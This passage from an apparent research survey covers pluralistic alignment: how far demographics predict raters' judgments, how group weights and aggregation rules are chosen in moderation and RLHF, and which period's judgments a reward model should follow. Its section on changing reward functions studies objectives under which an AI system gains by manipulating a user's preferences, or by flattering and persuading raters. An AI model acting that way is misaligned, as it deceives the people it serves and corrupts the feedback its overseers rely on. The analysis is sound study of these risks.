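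On most tasks, a juror's demographic group will explain little of how they rate. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed three datasets in which many people rated the same texts for offensiveness. No single attribute, such as age, gender or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups, and overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%.

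### Predicting individual raters

If group membership is only weakly related to a person's ratings, adding it to a model should do little to improve predictions for that person. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the toxicity data that Jury Learning used. They started from a model with a separate output layer for each rater and added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The added layers did not significantly improve predictions, and assigning raters to groups at random worked just as well.

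In *Beyond Demographics*, a larger study by an overlapping team, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on ratings from 2,614 people across five tasks, such as judging how polite an email is or how intimate a tweet is. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions of how raters in the training data would judge new texts, but the gain almost disappeared for raters who were not in that data.

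Demographics improved the model most for raters with a combination of attributes that nobody else shared, because their profile identified them individually. Raters with common profiles saw no consistent gain. Giving the model an anonymous rater ID worked much better than giving it demographics, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same toxicity data. They argue that single attributes are too coarse, and used each rater's full profile instead. Their F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.543 to 0.645 on toxicity and from 0.608 to 0.725 on hate speech. But nearly all the raters in their hate speech test set were also in the training set, so the model could again have used detailed profiles to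 identify individual raters. Their comparison model was also weak, since it had to learn a separate output layer for each rater from about 20 labels.

The same caution applies to Xu and colleagues' demographic model. On four of their five datasets, 85% to 92% of the test raters had also appeared in training. The model did best on the toxicity dataset, where the overlap was only 40%, but it also takes each rater's identity as an input, so the result doesn't show how much demographics contributed.

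Demographic information does seem to help a little. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, divided a hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways, always testing on raters the model hadn't seen. Demographics helped most when raters in the training data mostly agreed and those in the test data often didn't. Larger training sets also helped. But even in the most favourable of four set-ups, the gain was 1.3 points, from 64.7 to 66.0 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the other three, it was 0.2 points or less.

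To predict a particular juror's ratings, a deployer should look at that person's past ratings. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) found that past ratings predicted new ones best. Value profiles came second. These are short descriptions of a person's values that a language model writes after reading their ratings. Demographics usually came last, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation predicted answers well.

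Jury seats could be reserved for groups that share values instead of demographics. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into two groups by value profile, they kept 60% of the useful information about individual raters in a chatbot safety dataset and 51% in a political survey. On hate speech and moral judgments, even eight groups kept much less. A jury of value groups would represent differences of opinion better on some tasks, but it would not satisfy someone who wants seats for women or Black people because of who they are.

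### Predicting groups and populations

Demographics are more useful for predicting averages. Wang and colleagues explain this by splitting each rating into an expected part, which may depend on the person's demographics, and a personal part, which doesn't. If the personal part has variance σ² and is independent between raters, then for the average of n raters

expected squared error = error in predicting the expected part + σ²/n

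Better demographic information can reduce only the first term. The second term is so large for a single rater that this reduction is hard to see, but with 50 raters the second term is one fiftieth of the size.

Wang and colleagues gave nine language models a description of each rater and asked them to reason about how it might affect the rating. Accuracy on individual ratings hardly changed, from 0.587 to 0.588, but the mean squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.235 for group averages and from 0.191 to 0.128 for the average of all raters.

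Some of that improvement had little to do with particular groups, because the descriptions seem to have made the models predict more disagreement in general. Without demographic information, the models predicted in 37.1% of cases that fewer than one person in ten would find the text offensive. With it, they did so in 25.6% of cases. Fewer than one in ten people actually found the text offensive in 16.8% of cases.

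In a simulated jury, one seat labelled with a group is therefore very weak evidence of the group's view. The median of 100 juries draws on many members of the group, so it can reflect a small average difference, but only if those members are real raters whose judgments the model has learned.

### Filling seats by description alone

A developer without enough raters from a group might ask a language model to answer as a member of that group would. This is cheap, but it can make the group's representation worse. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings with those of real people, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. When models trained to follow instructions were told to judge offensiveness as a Black rater, their similarity to Black raters was 0.074 lower than when they were given no demographic instructions.

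The models exaggerated the differences between groups when given a demographic label. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 higher for offensiveness than raters as a whole, but the label raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 higher than everyone else's, yet asking for a woman's view raised the scores by 0.039. Models without instruction training did better, and on average across the three tasks the labels moved their answers closer to every group's.

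Adding more detail doesn't solve the problem. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five tasks with five models. Agreement with real raters was usually highest with one to three attributes and fell when the prompt included all of them. On toxicity, where the method worked best, four of the five models improved with a short description. On politeness, four of the five did best with no description, and adding race cut one model's agreement score from 0.349 to 0.252. A prompted model may therefore represent a juror described as "a Black LGBTQ+ woman" less accurately than one described as "a woman".

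### What this means for the moderators' reasons

Demographics only weakly predict ratings, which affects some of the moderators' reasons more than others. Someone can believe that women should hold half the jury seats even if men and women judge comments alike, just as people want women in parliament whether or not women vote differently from men. The weak link does mean, however, that a balanced jury may reach much the same verdicts as an unbalanced one.

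The argument from relevant experience is easier to challenge, because it assumes that members of a group notice something that others miss. Most of the datasets above cover a broad range of texts, which may hide differences between groups. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters did. They expect group information to be more useful when the content is about the group. A deployer can check this before reserving seats by comparing how members and non-members rate comments about the group. If their ratings differ, the deployer has a reason to change the jury for those comments, but not for every comment on the platform.

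## Group weights: how much each group's judgment counts

A deployer can give a group more say on comments about itself without changing any jury seats, by keeping every group's predicted judgment and changing how much each one counts. The toxicity model by Gupta and colleagues allows this because it multiplies the predicted judgment of each rater group a on a post about group t by a weight π(a, t) before adding them up. Asian raters can therefore count for more on posts about Asian people than on other posts. Suppose 70% of Asian raters and 40% of all other raters would call a post about Asian people toxic. If Asian raters have a weight of 0.5 and other raters have the rest, the total for "toxic" is 0.55 and the system flags the post. If Asian raters have a weight of 0.25, the total is 0.475 and the system doesn't flag it.

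### Whether the trained model is free of such choices

Gupta and colleagues are right that the weights affect only how the predictions are combined, since training doesn't use π. But their conclusion that the trained model therefore contains no implicit choice of viewpoint is too strong.

Their main dataset, a collection of social media posts rated for hate speech, recorded seven racial groups. They dropped three (Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander) because some combinations of rater and target had too few labels. Those groups therefore have a weight of zero, whatever π is chosen later.

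White raters supplied about 76% of the remaining 50,729 labels. Training counts every label equally, and all groups share the part of the network that turns a post into a vector. That part therefore learns mostly from White raters which features of a text matter. Asian raters judging posts about Asian people supplied only 621 labels, so the model predicts their judgments largely from other people's. Giving those predictions full weight in deployment doesn't make them more accurate. Retraining on equal numbers of labels from each group would show how much the imbalance matters.

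### Results under a single set of weights

Gupta and colleagues compared their model with two others. One adds the rater's group to the post as extra text, and the other has a separate classifier for each targeted group but no information about raters. On macro-F1, a version of the F1 accuracy score that counts small and large groups equally, their model scored 0.65, the extra-text model 0.55, and the separate classifiers 0.49.

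They also measured recall, the share of toxic posts that a model catches. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest recall was 0.17 for their model, 0.23 for the extra-text model and 0.29 for the separate classifiers. Compared with the separate classifiers, their model raised recall from 0.61 to 0.70 for Black people, the group with the highest recall, and from 0.32 to 0.53 for Asian people, the group with the lowest.

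All these results put the whole weight on the targeted group, so they can't show which weights are best. They may also exaggerate the new model's lead over the separate classifiers. A model with no information about raters learns to predict something like the average rater, who in this dataset is usually White, but it is then scored against the targeted group's labels. Scoring the same models under equal weights would take little extra work and would show how much of the lead depends on the choice of weights.

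In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict how different demographic groups in a country would answer survey questions. They combined the same predictions using either population weights or equal weights, then measured the distance from the real national results. The average distance was slightly smaller with equal weights for all four models, ranging from 0.267 to 0.287, compared with 0.275 to 0.288 with population weights.

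Equal weights produced a lower total error than population weights. This is surprising because the target was the opinion of the whole population, and population weights would be correct if every group's prediction were perfect. But the predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so giving those groups less weight reduced the total error. Because equal weights were compensating for a fault in the model, the result is not evidence that they are fairer. Wu and colleagues also say that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule.

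Inverse weights, meant to favour small groups, gave almost the same results as equal weights because the formula produces nearly equal weights when there are many groups. A group with population share w gets a weight of (1 − w)/(n − 1), where n is the number of groups. With 30 groups, shares of 10% and 1% become weights of 3.1% and 3.4%.

### Weights in proportion to population

The best argument for population weights is that people should count equally unless someone can justify an exception. If every member of the relevant public has the same weight, each group's weight equals its share of that public. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Who Should Be Generated?* about the characters that language models invent, but it applies equally well to raters. For example, if a user asks for a story about a chief executive in the United States, the model has to pick a gender,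 and an evaluator has to decide what mix of genders to expect over many stories.

Population weights can also limit manipulation. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a condition that limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The limit depends on the group's share of the population, so a small group can't take control by exaggerating.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, put population weights into practice with a method for selecting citizens' assemblies. Starting from the raters in the PRISM dataset, they set up a lottery over panels of 145 people that match US adults on seven attributes, such as age, religion and education. They trained some models on the preferences of one such panel. They trained others on everyone's preferences, weighting each rater by the probability q_i that the lottery would select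 them:

training loss = (1/145) · Σ_i q_i · L_i

L_i is the average loss on rater i's comparisons, so people who rated more conversations don't count for more. This loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw.

Sana and colleagues tested the models using 75 principles that a representative panel of Americans had helped to write. The models trained on a single panel came first under all six ranking methods, and the weighted version beat ordinary training. Population weights can therefore bring a model closer to a population's values, but the test presupposes that the model should follow that population, so the results can't be evidence that it should.

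The panels were also less representative than they sound. Some of the raters who filled the American quotas lived in other countries. The quotas covered one attribute at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 but hardly any women over 65.

One objection to population weights is that someone has to choose the population. Women are 33.0% of chief executives in the United States but 49.8% of its residents, so giving each person equal weight produces different group weights depending on which population is chosen. Zheng and colleagues choose the residents and defend the choice, but they deny that equal weight per person is a "neutral fallback". Using the training data's proportions doesn't avoid the choice, since this roughly reproduces the pooled model.

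The more serious objection is that a small minority can lose every time, even on questions that mainly affect its members. If a group is 5% of the population, its judgment changes the result only when everyone else is almost evenly divided.

### Equal weight for every group

Giving each group the same weight prevents the largest one from deciding everything. The US Senate does this by giving each state two seats, regardless of population. The case for equal weights is strongest when the groups themselves have a claim to be heard, such as when several communities share an institution and none agreed to let the largest one run it.

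The drawback is that individuals count unequally. If the public had the same racial mix as the labels in Gupta and colleagues' dataset, each Asian person would count about 11 times as much as each White person.

The effect of equal weights also depends on how the groups are divided. If a form lists Christians, Muslims, Jews and people with no religion, Christians get a quarter of the weight. If it lists Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians separately, Christians get half, although nobody's opinion has changed. Zheng and colleagues make the same objection. They scored, from 0 to 1, how far the characters invented by six language models were from a target mix. Replacing population targets with equal shares for each category changed the scores for the same characters by 0.28 to 0.36 on average.

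Groups also overlap. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a person can belong to several groups but receive only one policy. Treating every combination of groups as a separate group removes the overlap but turns K groups into up to 2^K. Ten groups could become 1,024, most with very few raters.

### More weight for knowledge or stake

Some people understand a post better than others. Gupta and colleagues give the example of "quite good", whose tone depends on whether the speaker is British or American. A rater who knows the speaker's dialect is more likely to read it correctly, which is a good reason to give that rater more weight. Gupta and colleagues also cite research in which people with negative beliefs about a group were less likely to label speech against it as hateful.

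A group's stake in the outcome is a separate reason to give its judgment more weight. Members of a targeted group suffer most if a hateful post stays up, so they have a strong claim to influence the decision even if they are no better than others at interpreting the post.

However, Gupta and colleagues note that a wrong decision can also harm the post's author, whose words a platform may remove unfairly. Their formula weights the raters' groups differently depending on the target, but it doesn't account for who wrote the post. If stakeholders set the weights themselves, someone would still have to decide who counts as a stakeholder.

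A reason to give a group more weight also doesn't determine how much more it should get. If the targeted group gets all the weight (π = 1), even a unanimous judgment from everyone else changes nothing. Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a corrective weighting must state its aim, the groups it affects, the size of the adjustment and who gives up weight. This seems reasonable, because the same formula could put all the weight on a group that wants to silence another. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call for deployers to disclose their weights.

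Weights that depend on the target also pose a practical problem, because the system has to identify the target and sometimes gets it wrong. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, the detector labelled the target as White in 1,147 of the 7,394 cases where the target was Asian. If the targeted group had been given full weight, White raters' predicted judgments would have decided those 1,147 cases.

### Priority to the worst-off group

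Any weighted average lets a large gain for some people make up for a large loss to others. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) illustrates this with a plain sum of welfare, which rates a world where half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 as equally good as one where everybody has 0.5. Someone who thinks the second world is better needs a different rule, such as scoring each output by the group that likes it least and choosing the output with the highest score.

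Priority for the worst-off can also come in degrees. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) studies a family of rules with one adjustable number, α:

combined score = (1/α) · log( (1/N) · Σ_i exp(α · r_i) )

Here r_i is the score from person or group i, and N is the number of people or groups. As α approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average, and as α goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. If two groups give an output scores of 1 and 3, the average is 2, α = −1 gives about 1.57, and the minimum is 1. A deployer who wants to help the worst-off without ignoring everyone else can pick a moderately negative α, but has to decide how negative it should be.

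The main objection to the minimum is that it gives one group, or even one person, too much control. The same paper describes a case in which all raters but one would give answer 1 a probability of 0.2 and answer 2 a probability of 0.8, while the remaining rater would give them 0.6 and 0.4. The rule takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales these to add up to 1. If everyone reports honestly, answer 1 gets one third. But if the lone rater reports 13/15 and 2/15 instead, answer 1 gets 0.6, which is what that rater wanted. The lone rater can do this however many other raters there are.

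Training on the minimum can also fail to help the group it is meant to protect. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained a small language model to match survey answers from many countries, with each country as one group. They compared the minimum, the average and the maximum with an adaptive rule. This rule gives more influence to groups the model has served badly so far and returns to the average once the groups' scores are similar. It gave the most equal results while keeping overall alignment competitive. In similar experiments, *APPA* (2026) found that training on the minimum often gave fairly equal results but left the worst-served group with a lower score than adaptive weights did. Someone who accepts the principle may therefore do better with a method that doesn't optimise the minimum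 directly.

The fairness index in the study by Srewa and colleagues measures how similar the groups' scores are, not how high they are. Three groups that each score 0.3 get a perfect index of 1, while groups that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 get about 0.99, even though every group is much better off in the second case.

### What happens when a model learns from one group

The choice between these principles matters only if different groups' feedback leads to different model behaviour. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender, on scales such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups,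 using direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model.

Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White people's feedback scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than models trained on Black people's. All three differences were statistically significant but small, about three to five percentage points, even though each comparison shifts all the weight from one group to the other. Most realistic changes in weights would probably have smaller effects.

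These results don't show that one group's feedback is better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs, and its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The groups themselves might have scored the outputs differently. In the original survey, conservative and Black participants found the responses more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so the groups apply different standards to the same text.

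The method for combining ratings had a larger effect than the choice of group. When several people had rated the same response, training on all their ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, training on their average by 0.229, and training on the majority's rating by 0.158. The difference between using the average and using the majority's rating is about twice the difference between using women's and men's feedback. The amount of data alone doesn't explain this difference, because both methods leave at most one rating per response.

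### What the weights multiply

Even when everyone agrees on the weights, the result can depend on what the system averages. Suppose a system must choose between responses y1 and y2. One group has a weight of 40% and prefers y1 with a probability of 0.99. The other has a weight of 60% and prefers y1 with a probability of 0.15. Averaging these probabilities is like counting votes:

0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.486

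This is below 0.5, so y2 wins. The alternative is to average the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are the difference between the two responses' scores, so this amounts to averaging the groups' reward functions. The log-odds are +4.60 for the smaller group and −1.73 for the larger one:

0.4 × 4.60 + 0.6 × (−1.73) ≈ +0.80

This is above zero, so y1 wins, with an implied probability of about 69%. Both calculations use the same groups, predictions and weights.

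With these predictions, y1 wins the vote count if the smaller group's weight is above 41.7%, but it wins on log-odds if the weight is above 27.4%. Between those weights, the winner depends on what the deployer averages, so that choice matters more than whether the group gets 30% or 40%.

The argument for averaging log-odds is that it accounts for strength of preference. The smaller group is nearly certain, while the larger group leans less heavily the other way. But if 99 out of 100 members of the smaller group prefer y1 only slightly, averaging log-odds gives the group more weight because its members agree rather than because they have more at stake.

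Log-odds are also sensitive to small errors in probabilities near 0 and 1. If the smaller group's true probability of preferring y1 were 0.93 instead of 0.99, y2 would win on log-odds too. Vote counting is much less sensitive to these errors, but it can give a minority no influence on the result. Here, y1 would lose the vote count even if the smaller group preferred it with a probability of 1.

Existing systems differ on this point, often without any explicit decision. Gupta and colleagues' formula averages probabilities. If a low-rank reward model uses the average of its raters' weights, it averages their scores, and therefore log-odds. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that in standard training, the choice of loss function determines which aggregation rule the reward model follows. An engineer who chooses a loss because it trains reliably may therefore choose an aggregation rule without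 meaning to.

A rule that gives priority to the worst-off group needs still more information, because comparisons don't reveal which group is worse off. Suppose the smaller group's scores are 4.60 for y1 and 0 for y2, and the larger group's are 0 for y1 and 1.73 for y2. The responses tie, because the lowest score for each is 0. Adding 1 to both of the larger group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes y1 win, because y1's lowest score rises to 1 while y2's stays at 0. Adding 1 to the smaller group's scores instead makes y2 win. A deployer therefore has to set a common zero point before applying the rule, for example by assuming that every group's least preferred response is equally bad for it. Averages avoid this problem, because the added constant changes both responses' averages by the same amount.

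*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes two ways to make these choices easier. One is to learn the aggregation rule from past decisions, which would reproduce the priorities of whoever made them. The other is to prepare a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of rules, and let people compare the policies before committing to a rule. The second seems more useful, because people can see how each policy behaves instead of judging a value of α or a choice between votes and log-odds in the abstract.

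## The reference date: which period's judgments apply

Opinions about what is harmful, rude or fair change, so a deployer that conditions a reward model on time has to pick a reference date, the date or period whose judgments the model will reproduce. Suppose the forum has collected ratings since 2016, and its model predicts that 44% of the 2016 raters and 56% of the 2026 raters would call a comment harmful. With a removal threshold of 50%, the forum keeps the comment if the reference date is 2016 and removes it if the date is 2026.

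### Why two dates can give different answers

The answers may differ between periods because people changed their minds, because the forum asked different people, or because the answers are noisy. Each explanation calls for a different response.

Suppose the forum recruits its raters in Canada and Ireland. In both years, 70% of the Canadians and 30% of the Irish call the comment harmful, but the Canadian share of the raters rises from 35% to 65%. The predictions are then

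2016: 0.35 × 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.44

2026: 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.56

Neither country's opinion has changed, so by choosing a year, the forum is choosing how much weight to give each country. If it weighted them equally, the result would be 50% in both years.

Noise can produce the same gap. If the forum asked 100 people in each year and opinion stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference of 12 points or more about 9% of the time. With 1,000 people in each year, this would almost never happen. A drop in how carefully raters work can also look like a change in opinion, and adding more raters doesn't fix that. If 30% of people think a comment is harmful but a fifth of all answers are slips, the recorded share is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 38%.

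If the same people have changed their minds, neither new group weights nor more data will remove the difference between their earlier and later judgments, and the forum has to choose which to use. To find out whether they have changed their minds, someone has to ask them again.

### Asking the same people again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this for a moral question. They showed participants pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the organ. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions, on average 45 hours apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise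 them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

When participants saw the same pair of patients again, they changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Changes were rarest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They were more common when the features were evenly split, when a person's decisions drew on many features, and when the person took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude from these patterns that the instability in people's answers is more than random noise.

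The patterns are weak evidence for that conclusion. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with fixed preferences also switch sometimes, most often when the options are nearly tied. A person picks their favourite about 80% of the time when its lead is 1.4 and about 94% of the time when its lead is 2.75. Fixed preferences plus random error could therefore produce the whole range from 6% to 20%. The measure also combines answers given minutes apart with those given days apart. Separating them would help, because few people reconsider their values within a 22-minute session.

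A different measure gives better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. They applied the models from different sessions to 10,000 random pairs and measured how often the predictions agreed, after correcting for chance. Random error should lower this agreement equally for sessions two days apart and a week apart, but agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew. The correlation was statistically significant but small, at −0.12, and part of it could arise if inconsistent people left longer gaps between sessions.

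Some people were much less stable than others. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, and 147 people were stable on both while 153 were unstable on both. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. In three of four tests, its errors for that group also increased with the number of questions since training. For some people, a model can therefore start to go out of date within two weeks. The study can't show how far opinions move over ten years, and its participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases.

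### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's judgments, such as those from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those from tiredness or lapses of attention. But people's choices don't show which kind of change has occurred.

About half of the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and looking only at what mattered most, in which case their early answers are a better guide to their values. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, as people often do with unfamiliar questions, in which case their later answers are better. Someone who stops considering how many hours a patient can work will make the same choices under either explanation, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether an early or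 a late reference date is better.

The cause also affects which training method is suitable. Methods that favour recent data suit genuine changes of mind, while methods designed for mislabelled data suit arbitrary changes. A developer who misjudges the cause could train a model to treat answers given out of fatigue as people's latest opinions. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. This should help identify the cause, although people don't always know why they changed their answers.

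Even knowing exactly why raters' judgments changed may not settle whether the change was legitimate. Suppose moderators who have read thousands of insults stop calling mild ones harmful. One could say that the exposure has numbed them, or that it has given them a better sense of proportion. Both descriptions fit the same psychological facts, and choosing between them depends on how much abuse users should have to tolerate.

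### When one person has several reward functions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an AI system should do when a person's judgments change while the system is in use. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot follow both the earlier request and the later one.

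They write the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where the system takes action a in situation s and ends up in situation s′. θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning everything about them that affects their judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. This resembles a reward model conditioned on a date, r(x, y, t), except that the system's actions can change θ.

Including beliefs in θ makes the definition very broad. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a change in belief alone should generally not count as a change in the reward function. If raters in 2020 approved of a comment because they believed a false rumour, the forum can evaluate the comment using the correct facts without having to choose between the values of 2020 and those of 2026. In practice, though, reward models learn from people's judgments without separating beliefs from values.

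A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. A policy here means a rule for what the system does in each situation. In symbols, there is no policy π that maximises

E_π[ Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

for every reachable θ. People can change a great deal without creating this problem, as long as the same policy is best before and after the change. For the forum, a comment that falls below the threshold in every year raises no question about the date.

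In the main example, an AI system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories at each step. Bob initially assigns a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. But if he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and assigns +100 to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state. Each version of Bob wants his own preference to apply even at times when he is the other version, so no policy is best for both.

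The system needs an objective that specifies which version's rewards to add up. Carroll and colleagues discuss several such objectives, and the table applies six of them to Bob over three steps. For each one, it compares the total reward from always leaving him alone with the total from always showing him conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
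|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Bob as he is at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Natural-shift | Bob as he would have been without the system | 30 | −300 |
| Privileged: original Bob | One version, chosen in advance | 30 | −300 |
| Privileged: converted Bob | One version, chosen in advance | −300 | 300 |
| Pareto | Every version of Bob | Allowed | Ruled out |

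### How each objective fails

The initial objective protects Bob only if the system starts interacting with him before his conversion. If it starts afterwards, it treats Bob the conspiracy theorist as the initial Bob, and will keep turning him back into one even if he returns to his original state. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A developer who trains a reward model once and keeps using it does something similar, because the reference date remains the date of training even if people's judgments later change.

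Following the initial objective can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now gives being a poet a reward of −10 at every step.

Under the real-time objective, the person living through each moment judges it, which can reward a system for making people easier to please. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Over three, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, because the later rewards outweigh his initial objection. Carroll and colleagues proved more generally that, in a class of simple cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change a person if their average long-run reward can be higher after the change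 than it could ever be without it.

The sum also assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale. If the converted Bob's rewards were a tenth as large, showing him conspiracy theories for n steps would give −100 + 10(n − 1), or 10n − 110. This is always less than the 10n from leaving him alone, so the system would never convert him. Yet dividing his rewards by ten doesn't change which option he prefers. Anyone who adds up judgments from different dates has to decide how a strong objection in one period compares with one in another.

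The final objective uses the person's judgment in hindsight, which is appealing because people often understand their choices better afterwards. But it gives no weight to the original Bob's objection, so converting him is the best policy even with a single step. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles standard RLHF, in which raters compare responses after reading them. By then, a response may already have flattered or persuaded the rater, and training rewards responses that do this.

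The natural-shift objective tries to let people change without letting the system do the changing. It weights each version of the person by how likely that version would have been if the system had done nothing:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | no action) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

This leaves Bob alone, but it still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the system. It also can't give weight to improvements in judgment that only the system could bring about. For a widely used chatbot, the weights would have to come from an estimate of how public opinion would have developed without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

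Under the privileged objective, someone decides which version is right. Most people would choose the original Bob, but they can't get that answer from the rewards. Carroll and colleagues make this point with Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue even when she is tired. Her rewards are exactly the same as Bob's, so a rule that looks only at rewards can't favour both the original Bob and the energised Diana. People who favour both do so because of what they think of conspiracy theories and exercise.

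The Pareto objective avoids choosing a version. It first requires that every version of the person consider the policy at least as good as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(no action) for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total reward that version θ expects from policy π. The system picks, from the policies that pass, one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues say this requirement generalises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, under which people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial. This objective is the most cautious of the six, and in Bob's case it allows only inaction.

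This caution makes it a poor rule for choosing between dates. If a forum consulted raters from every period, each period would have a veto, and adding the 16th-century raters Freedman simulated would leave very little that everyone could approve. The outcome would also depend on what the forum counts as inaction. When raters from 2016 and 2026 disagree about a comment, it stays up if the forum shows comments until it removes them, but stays hidden if the forum has to approve comments first.

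Carroll and colleagues tested eight objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are. In the examples, the system knows every version of the person perfectly, so better data wouldn't remove the conflict.

### Parfit on desires a person no longer has

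Philosophers have long asked whether people should give weight to values they have given up or don't yet hold. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares two theories. According to the Self-interest Theory, people should do what is best for their life as a whole, with equal concern for all its parts. According to the Present-aim Theory, what people have most reason to do depends on what they want or value now.

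Parfit objects that the Self-interest Theory treats persons and times inconsistently. It allows me to care specially about my own life because it is mine, but it doesn't allow me to care specially about my present aims because they are present. He argues that if a reason can apply to me without applying to everyone, it can also apply to me now without applying to me at other times.

His main test case is a man whose strongest desire for fifty years is to help save Venice, and who pays regularly into a preservation fund. Then a new passion replaces that desire, and he stops caring about the city. If desires from every part of his life count equally, and longer-lasting desires count for more, he may have most reason to keep paying, even though he will never again want to.

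A man who once wanted Venice saved but no longer cares can't dismiss the old desire as one that was only meant to last while he felt it. Wanting to swim this evening if one still feels like it is a desire of that kind, but he wanted Venice saved whether or not he went on caring. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted to be a poet, even if he later came to want something else. He thinks most people would find it hard to believe that this gives him a strong reason to write poems now. But if people may ignore past desires because they are past, it is harder to explain why they must give future desires the same weight as present ones.

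The case for giving priority to present desires is strongest when those desires rest on value judgments. Parfit takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values risk and spontaneity but expects that in twenty years he will value wealth and security. To give both sets of values equal weight, he would have to treat values he now considers worthless as no less justified than the ones he now holds. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational.

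Later values don't deserve more weight merely because they came later. People may grow wiser, but they also lose their ideals and their judgment, and Parfit sees no general reason to expect either improvement or decline. He also argues that if I already believe my later view will be better justified, I have in effect adopted it. A forum therefore needs a reason specific to the subject, such as new evidence about which kinds of abuse drive people away, to treat judgments from 2026 as better than those from 2016.

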